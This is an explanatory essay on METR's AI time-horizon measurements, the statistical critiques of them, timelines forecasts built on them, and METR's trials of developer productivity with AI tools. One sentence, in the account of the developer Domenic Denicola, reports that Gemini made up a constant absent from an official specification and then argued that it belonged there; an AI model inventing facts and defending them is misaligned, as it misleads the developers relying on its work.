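The bottom rows are extrapolated from a two-parameter curve, far beyond what the data can support, rather than measured. Raising b from 0.53 to 0.6 would nearly triple the 99% figure. Kwa estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would complete only 98% of them, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. The lack of real measurements is a serious problem for anyone who wants to hand over work that has to be right nearly every time.

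Even the 50% figure depends on the fit. In March METR corrected a mistake that had made all the curves too shallow, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure as 5.3 to 66 hours.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry showed that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its performance improves. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised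 their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

### Witkin's objections

Witkin first criticizes the tasks. In most of them, nobody else is acting, the surroundings change only when the model changes them, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. METR itself listed these differences from real work and scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning how closely they resemble difficult real work. On the messier half, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

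Witkin mainly criticizes the human times. The original suite had 170 tasks, 97 of them from the HCAST set, which supplied nearly all the tasks longer than a minute. METR had 286 successful human attempts at those 97 tasks, about three per task. It had recruited the people who attempted them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, so they were not a random sample of engineers.

METR paid the people who did its tasks $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin objects that they earned more by working slowly. METR also offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin considers them too uncertain to matter because only the fastest person on a task received one. This may underrate the bonus, which was the person's hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on the task. Someone who took longer by a quarter of that average would gain only if this cut their chance of being fastest by less than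 25 percentage points. With about three people on a task, it isn't clear that working slowly would earn them more. Hourly pay may still have slowed people down, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Witkin has much stronger evidence from a small comparison in METR's own paper. METR timed people on real problems from its own code, and the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times as fast as the baseliners. So a model that can do five hours of a baseliner's work might replace an hour or less of a specialist's work.

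METR accepts that its task times are probably too long for experts who know the project, and defines a task's length by how long a capable newcomer would take. The measure is reasonable on that definition, but many people who share the chart leave the definition out. An employer can't use the chart's vertical axis to tell how much of an experienced engineer's week a model could take over.

Witkin also suspected models had memorised answers. About a third of the HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in the suite had solutions on the public internet. Barry tested this by recalculating the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, some up and some down, which counts against widespread memorisation. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of long machine-learning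 tasks, and Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thought the model was probably just good at this type of task. If so, the drop shows how far a few tasks can move a horizon near the top of the range.

### Why the slope survives most of them

If METR's figures for how long tasks take humans were all five times too high, every horizon would be five times too high as well, but the doubling time would not change. Correcting the error would lower the line on METR's logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Kwa considers the slope one of the paper's most important results and says that nobody should care much about any single model's horizon. For example, Opus 4.5's estimated horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa has "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

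Witkin had already heard the argument that a constant error wouldn't change the growth rate, and replied that the error is probably not constant. A specialist can't do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else, but might finish an eight-hour task in two hours. If so, the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks, and horizons are growing more slowly.

How much more slowly the true horizon grows depends on how the error grows with task length. Suppose true length is proportional to measured length raised to a power c. If c is 0.8, a task that measures ten times as long as another is really only 6.3 times as long (10^0.8). When the horizon METR measures doubles in time T, the true horizon grows by a factor of 2^c, so its doubling time is T/c. With c at 0.8, a measured doubling time of seven months means a true doubling time of 8.75 months.

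The engineers who were 5 to 18 times as fast suggest how small c might be. Kwa notes that METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. If the error grows steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of k on the longest, then c = 1 − log k / log 10,000. A factor of 5 gives a c of 0.83 and lengthens the doubling time from seven months to about 8.5. A factor of 18 gives 0.69 and about 10 months. Because the range of task lengths is so wide, even a harsh version of Witkin's objection leaves horizons more than doubling every year over the long run.

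The evidence that progress has sped up is more fragile, because it rests on a narrower range. METR's doubling time for the whole period from 2019 is 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it is 131 days on the newer suite. The horizons of those models rise about 90-fold, from three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to just over five hours for Opus 4.5. A fivefold error that built up over that range would make c about 0.64 and lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to about 204, removing most of the apparent acceleration. Kwa reports a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging the speed-up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no human times. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

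The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from the original 170 tasks to the newer 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The change lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR considers the new suite better, but says that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

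### The reanalyses of autumn 2026

Witkin argued that METR's confidence intervals were far too narrow because they ignored uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler tested this in November 2026 by including that uncertainty when calculating the time horizons, and found that the intervals widened by only 14%.

Barry's analysis helps explain why the effect is so small even with only about three attempts per task. About 80% of individual baseliners finish within a factor of three of a task's typical time. If three people's times vary independently by that much, their geometric mean will usually be within a factor of 2.4 of the typical time. That is a large error for one task, but a horizon depends on many tasks, so overestimates on some partly cancel underestimates on others.

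Errors in the same direction don't cancel, and ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. It would barely change the doubling time, which fits Kwa's claim that the slope is more reliable than the individual horizons.

Stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data from METR. If so, METR's recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks. In the formula above, c would be greater than 1, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. This bias would work against the one that worries Witkin, and the published data are not enough to determine which is larger.

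Noise in the estimates of task length probably also makes the best models' horizons too high, since some tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated them. Barry's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is plausible. Limiting every task to eight hours lowers recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks don't explain the long horizons.

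Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a given model by the same amount. In October 2026 they used results from 26 models to estimate the relationship without assuming its shape. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all.

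A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both rise tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart. This is an example of the uneven scales Lewis complains about. In the recordings METR reviewed, baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time doesn't make the task itself harder, so it may be one cause of the unevenness.

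Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's did, by all twelve measures they tried. The improvement was mostly for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their curves were nearly the same as METR's. They also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's chart seems to measure software ability well even where its conversion into hours and minutes is wrong.

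They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially, but they warned that difficulty might flatten again, or rise more steeply, on tasks longer than those METR had tested. They also assumed that the tasks represent real work. Witkin attacked that assumption first, and better statistics can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

### Horizons outside software

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to operate a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for visual computer use. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real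 world at about two minutes.

For some work the method barely applies, because how long a task takes a human doesn't predict whether a model will fail it. METR found only a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos. OpenAI found none between success and the price of freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Kwa still doesn't know why. Fitting a curve will always produce a horizon, but if success hardly falls as tasks get longer, the horizon is little help in predicting which tasks the model can do.

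*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found it useful for ranking models. A curve with a different shape gave nearly the same rankings and horizons of roughly similar size. But according to the paper, the horizons describe one set of problems and depend on which people supply the human times. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of task and who was timed.

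Faster recent growth may also be limited to some fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model is trained by rewarding correct results. Progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

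If a program can score a test's tasks, developers can train models on similar tasks. Kwa concludes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, which is hard for a small nonprofit.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the suite to measure well, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published results that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, the horizon of the leading models was still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold with the original doubling time of seven months.

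Cunningham's warning still applies if the times for the longest tasks are again estimates. But the error would have to be very large to explain the faster growth. For the true doubling time to be seven months rather than 3.6, c would have to be about 0.51, meaning that a task that looked ten times as long as another was really only about three times as long. So some acceleration seems likely on tasks a computer can mark, though 3.6 months may overstate it.

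The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. They failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. According to Faisal's summary, no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The accounts differ, though a design can come close to an acceptable standard without being one that METR would use.

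Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If experts have to judge each answer, testing is slow and people may disagree about what counts as success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam found that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect because Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into horizons instead of using METR's measurements. Companies' internal tasks may also include requests that nobody could have completed, which would make the models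 look worse.

The figures support Naam's view that people should not read METR's chart as a measure of how much real work a model can do, even inside an AI company. But METR had said it expected horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. The gap of 33 to 41 times is smaller than that, and about the same size as the gap METR found between software and visual computer use.

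## The time horizon as evidence for short or long timelines

Forecasters turn METR's chart into a date by choosing a task length they think matters, such as a month of human work, and working out when the trend will reach it. Two people who accept all of METR's measurements can still get dates decades apart. They may choose different task lengths, or disagree about whether the doubling time will change and whether other work will follow the same trend as software.

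### From a horizon to a date

The number of doublings still needed is:

n = log2(target / current horizon)

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A working month of 167 hours is about 35 times as long, so the number of doublings needed to reach it, n, is about 5.1. Multiplying n by the doubling time gives how long that would take.

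| Doubling time | Wait | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 36 months | November 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 18 months | May 2027 |

The slower rate comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and the faster one from METR's November 2026 update. At the slower rate, leading models would have had a horizon of about 16 hours by November 2026. Faisal put the horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week, so the slower rate has proved too low for this kind of task. The faster rate gives 49 hours, which is closer, but METR estimated that rate partly from the same models, so the match is not an independent test. Two more doublings from 40 hours would bring the horizon to a month of work, by mid-2027 at the faster rate or early 2028 at the slower one.

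Because the formula uses a logarithm, even a large error in the current horizon has a limited effect on the date. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than 20 hours, which at the faster rate means a wait of between about 11 and 23 months. The choice of target can matter more, since a working year is 12 times as long as a working month and adds another 3.6 doublings.

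The fast rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed much of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning. Developers had been expanding it very quickly from a small share of their computing budgets, which becomes harder once the share is large. The post therefore expected a return towards seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. The post estimated that if the fast pace continued through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months, probably enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies.

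### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

People with short timelines care about long tasks partly because AI research consists of them. Todd argues that if every AI researcher had ten digital engineers who could each complete multi-week projects alone, the field's productivity could more than double, and the resulting better models could speed up research again. Todd also thinks such systems could handle multi-year projects with a little oversight, because people can split those projects into shorter pieces.

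The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the best-known source of short timelines. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group later built a mathematical model to forecast a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

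The AI Futures Project's model tracks "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast based its estimate of the effective compute needed for human-level AI on the computation required to train a human brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050. The AI Futures Project instead used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Its model then simulates how quickly companies will reach that amount, including the effect of AI speeding up research along the way.

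*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's newer results had persuaded him that horizons were doubling every four months, not every five and a half. He had also been so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

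Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about an hour in February 2026. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take about 11 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that would happen in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 therefore depends on the doublings getting faster.

One argument for expecting time horizons to grow faster than exponentially is that an AI that could do any coding task a person can do, however long, would have no finite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must speed up at some point. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show when that would happen, and horizons could double steadily for another decade first. AI that helps with AI research is a more specific reason to expect faster growth soon, and the size of that effect has to be measured.

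Small changes in the doubling time add up to a large effect. The dates below start from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon and assume that the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | One-year horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | May 2028 |
| the same time | Autumn 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | Early 2032 |

The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter that plays a similar role. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa warned that this parameter alone could move the predicted date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. Kwa's own model has eight parameters instead of 33 and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research in about 2032.

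The AI Futures Project came to share much of this concern. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They now gave most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

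In the simplest version of this method, (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in mid-2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32 would add less than four months, while a current uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 would add about a year. Company surveys suggest a much higher current uplift, but the forecasters acknowledge that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

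By November the group's timelines were much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

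Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimates for November, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

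The February date deserves less weight than the others. The model gave less than a 4% chance to what then happened, so its structure may be wrong, and the few simulations that match will tend to have unusually aggressive settings. Lifland and colleagues called their search for what had gone wrong in the model highly preliminary. METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall rate was also uncertain, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would have been unsurprising. The simpler methods agree fairly well, but several use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate from it, so they could share the same error. Still, none of the simpler methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, so Witkin's objections to the chart do not refute them.

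### Reliability, context and other kinds of work

The usual argument for longer timelines is that most valuable work differs from METR's tasks. In May 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) asked why people were still writing their own emails, most of which take far less time.

Ho thought the main reason was that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of task. If researchers had tested chess, computers in the early 1990s would have seemed to have horizons of hours or days. But on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the best models at the time completed little more than 40% of the tasks, while people completed about 73% and needed a median of under two minutes per task.

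Ho added that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or higher, and that time horizons at that rate are far shorter. Many jobs also require information that nobody has written down. To answer an email about a project, an AI may need to know what two people said over lunch and what the sender hopes will happen next. Even if the model could write a perfect reply, recording this information would raise privacy problems and require companies to reorganise their work.

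Ho also disputed that people can simply split long projects into short ones. If they could keep splitting without limit, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. Splitting a project creates new work, because someone has to pass information between the pieces and find out which piece caused a failure. Todd's multi-week pieces would need far less of this extra work than one-second pieces, but we don't know how much less.

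These differences do not by themselves justify timelines of several decades. For example, the 40- to 100-fold gap between time horizons for software and visual computer use amounts to 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, computer use would be about two years behind. If they doubled every seven months, it would be three or four years behind. For the delay to reach decades, AI would also have to improve more slowly at messy work, or stop improving at it.

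In the comments under Ho's essay, a reader expected slower improvement on tasks closer to economic value. Kwa disagreed, predicting that these tasks would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates", although Kwa had found in early comparisons that growth rates varied significantly between fields.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that growth may be slower because finding out what would count as a solution is often part of scientific discovery, which leaves developers without an automatic test to train models on. The essay compares METR's extrapolation to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the moon landing.

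One reader replied that the trend might be useful even without a theory to explain it, like the predictable improvement in language models' accuracy with scale. METR found similar trends on its messier and tidier tasks, which supports that view. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, so the finding is weak evidence about scientific discovery or running a company.

### Naam's comparison with companies' own data

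Until late 2026, both sides had little data on how well AI did real work inside the companies that build it. In November, Naam used new figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart and *AI 2027* exaggerate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Naam also argued that benchmark designers favour tasks a computer can mark, and so miss much of the messiness of real work. Naam praised the forecasters for doing their best without such data, but thought they should now change their minds.

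At an 80% success rate, Naam's time horizon estimates from Epoch AI's index were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam said the gap was widening because OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

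OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can check Naam's figure by fitting METR's formula to the midpoints of these ranges. The October results imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes. The 80% figure is a rough extrapolation, since both ranges cover much longer tasks.

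The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. So the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, which supports Naam's claim of slow growth. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, doubling every five months. This rate is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original one, so progress on real work looks slow or fast depending on the success rate chosen.

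OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed the work they gave the agents, so the figures do not isolate the models' improvement. If staff handed over harder work as the agents got better, the agents improved faster than the table suggests. Results also varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding unaided 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems but only 25% when writing code to run finished models.

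An agent that often needs help can still be very useful. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Yet the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents.

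Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) fits Naam's argument. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

One of the three objections Naam's essay addresses is that Epoch AI's index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. This seems right about the 26.7-hour figure. METR's 50% horizon for leading models was about 40 hours, and its 80% horizons have often been a quarter of the 50% ones or less, which suggests an 80% horizon of ten hours at most. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably too high. But a large gap remains without the index, since 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data.

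Another objection is that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks at every length had been impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 12-fold.

The two sets of figures may also measure human time differently. METR times people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as engineers who knew it. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, this difference alone could account for much of the gap.

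The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable figures, and he criticised Anthropic for keeping METR's best evidence secret. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence about Anthropic. Both sides could therefore be right about the companies they examined. Comparable task data from Anthropic would do more to resolve the disagreement than another benchmark.

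Even if Naam is right about the 33-fold gap, it is only five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, the horizon on real work would reach any given length about 18 months later than on METR's tasks at the faster rate, or three years later at the slower one. If the gap widened, the delay could be far longer. OpenAI's 80% horizon would take about 14 years to reach a working month at the slow rate calculated above, but less than four years if it doubled every five months.

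### Expectations for 2027

If the 50% horizon on METR's tasks doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to about 400 by November 2027, compared with about 130 if it doubled every seven months. A result near 400 would count against the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected, but it would not refute Naam, whose argument is about real work.

Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to change much more visibly. If they are right, by the end of the year at least one company should be close to preferring AI researchers to human ones, and AI should be speeding up that company's progress by much more than 1.7 times. Google would also be unlikely to find no significant acceleration again, unless it had fallen far behind.

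Naam expects companies' internal data to stay far below the forecasts. If the trends in OpenAI's figures continued, its agents would have a 50% horizon of about 12 hours by October 2027 but an 80% horizon of less than half an hour. A company with agents that unreliable would still need people to check and fix much of their work. An 80% horizon of several days on the same kind of internal tasks would be strong evidence against Naam's view.

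## METR's trials of developer productivity

A time horizon measures what a model can do alone, but most programmers who use AI work alongside it. In July 2025, four months after its first time-horizon paper, METR reported a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. This meant that people who thought AI was advancing fast and people who thought it was overrated could both cite METR's research.

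### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task.

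The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI if they didn't expect it to help. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although almost everyone had expected them to take less time.

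| | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

The developers had some skill at estimating time. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

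Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their own code very well, and worked in large, complicated projects. The AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. The slowdown seemed larger on tasks developers already knew how to do, but the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

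### How people read the slowdown

*AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) called the result "shocking" because coding had been the strongest use of generative AI. Some sceptics expected the result to hold for most skilled programming and treated it as evidence against scenarios such as *AI 2027*. But the trial is weak evidence about timelines, because it measured how useful the tools were in early 2025, while forecasts of rapid progress depend on how fast the tools improve.

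Becker and colleagues took a much narrower view, writing that their results did not show that AI slows down most developers, or that future models would slow down these same 16. Earlier experiments had found speedups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as writing a very simple web server. AI might also help a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar code. Still, the trial's setting is important because experts do plenty of valuable work on large, old projects.

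The developer who blogs as cocoaphony (2025) called the gap between reported and measured productivity the "real takeaway" in *AI makes them slower*. METR (2025) also considered this gap a more robust finding than the slowdown itself, and thought about titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The statistics support that judgement, because the bottom of the interval, a 2% slowdown, is very close to no effect but still 22 percentage points away from the speedup developers thought they had experienced.

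METR led with the slowdown anyway. It was confident in the measurement, and the result was somewhat at odds with its own work on time horizons. If METR's staff were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would have passed their mistake on to readers.

Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, published an account of 19 tasks on jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript. AI was available for nine of them. One of the nine, a performance problem that Denicola had expected to solve in 30 minutes, took more than four hours. The AI did not follow the project's conventions even when neighbouring files contained many examples of them. In one case, Google's Gemini made up a constant that was not in the official specification, then produced arguments that it belonged there.

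Denicola wrote that some of the work was more fun with AI because getting an agent to do everything became a kind of game, but added, "I don't think it was faster." This suggests that enjoyment could lead people to overestimate their speed. Denicola doubted that inexperience with AI explained much of the slowdown, and expected larger gains from running several agents at once. The trial did not test that, since Denicola worked on one task at a time.

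### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as more developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code. Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the new data gave an unreliable picture of AI's effect. METR still published the estimates, which came from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

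| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The trials are better evidence that AI's effect improved between them than that AI was saving time by the second. Both of the new intervals include zero. But tasks went from taking 1.19 times as long with AI as without it to taking 0.82 times as long, a drop of 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that drop runs from about 5% to 50%. The comparison is imperfect because only ten of the original developers returned and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

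The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial.

An example shows how this biases the result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to 30 minutes.

| Tasks the developer submits | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Measured change |
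|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 120 minutes | 84 minutes | −30% |
| Eight, leaving out two that AI speeds up | 120 minutes | 97.5 minutes | −19% |
| Six, leaving out all four that AI speeds up | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 0% |

Random assignment cannot correct this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. If a second developer also has ten two-hour tasks and does all of them in half the time with AI, then AI cuts the two developers' total time by 40%. But if the second developer refuses to join and the first leaves out two of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will still report a cut of 19%.

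One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them when randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If the abandoned tasks were unusually slow, the remaining tasks made working without AI look faster than it was. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

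METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. This assumes that the developers withheld tasks on which AI would have helped, but in the first trial developers' expectations about AI had been badly wrong. Refusing to work without AI also doesn't prove that AI is faster, since people may find working with it easier or more enjoyable.

A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, suggests that developers could now predict, to some extent, where AI would save them time. AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. The overall speedup rose from 6% to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data. TFD chose these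 assumptions to favour a large effect, but the estimate may still be too low if the missing tasks were unlike any that developers submitted.

### A reversal or no result

*An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) presented METR's February post as news that things had changed since its earlier finding of a slowdown. Others went further, claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. (An 18% cut in time would be a 22% increase in speed.) Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not reported such a boost and that the data were too compromised to produce reliable results.

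*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, mistakenly reports that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". The estimate went from 19% more time to 18% less. METR's post may have contributed to the mistake with the phrase "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread.

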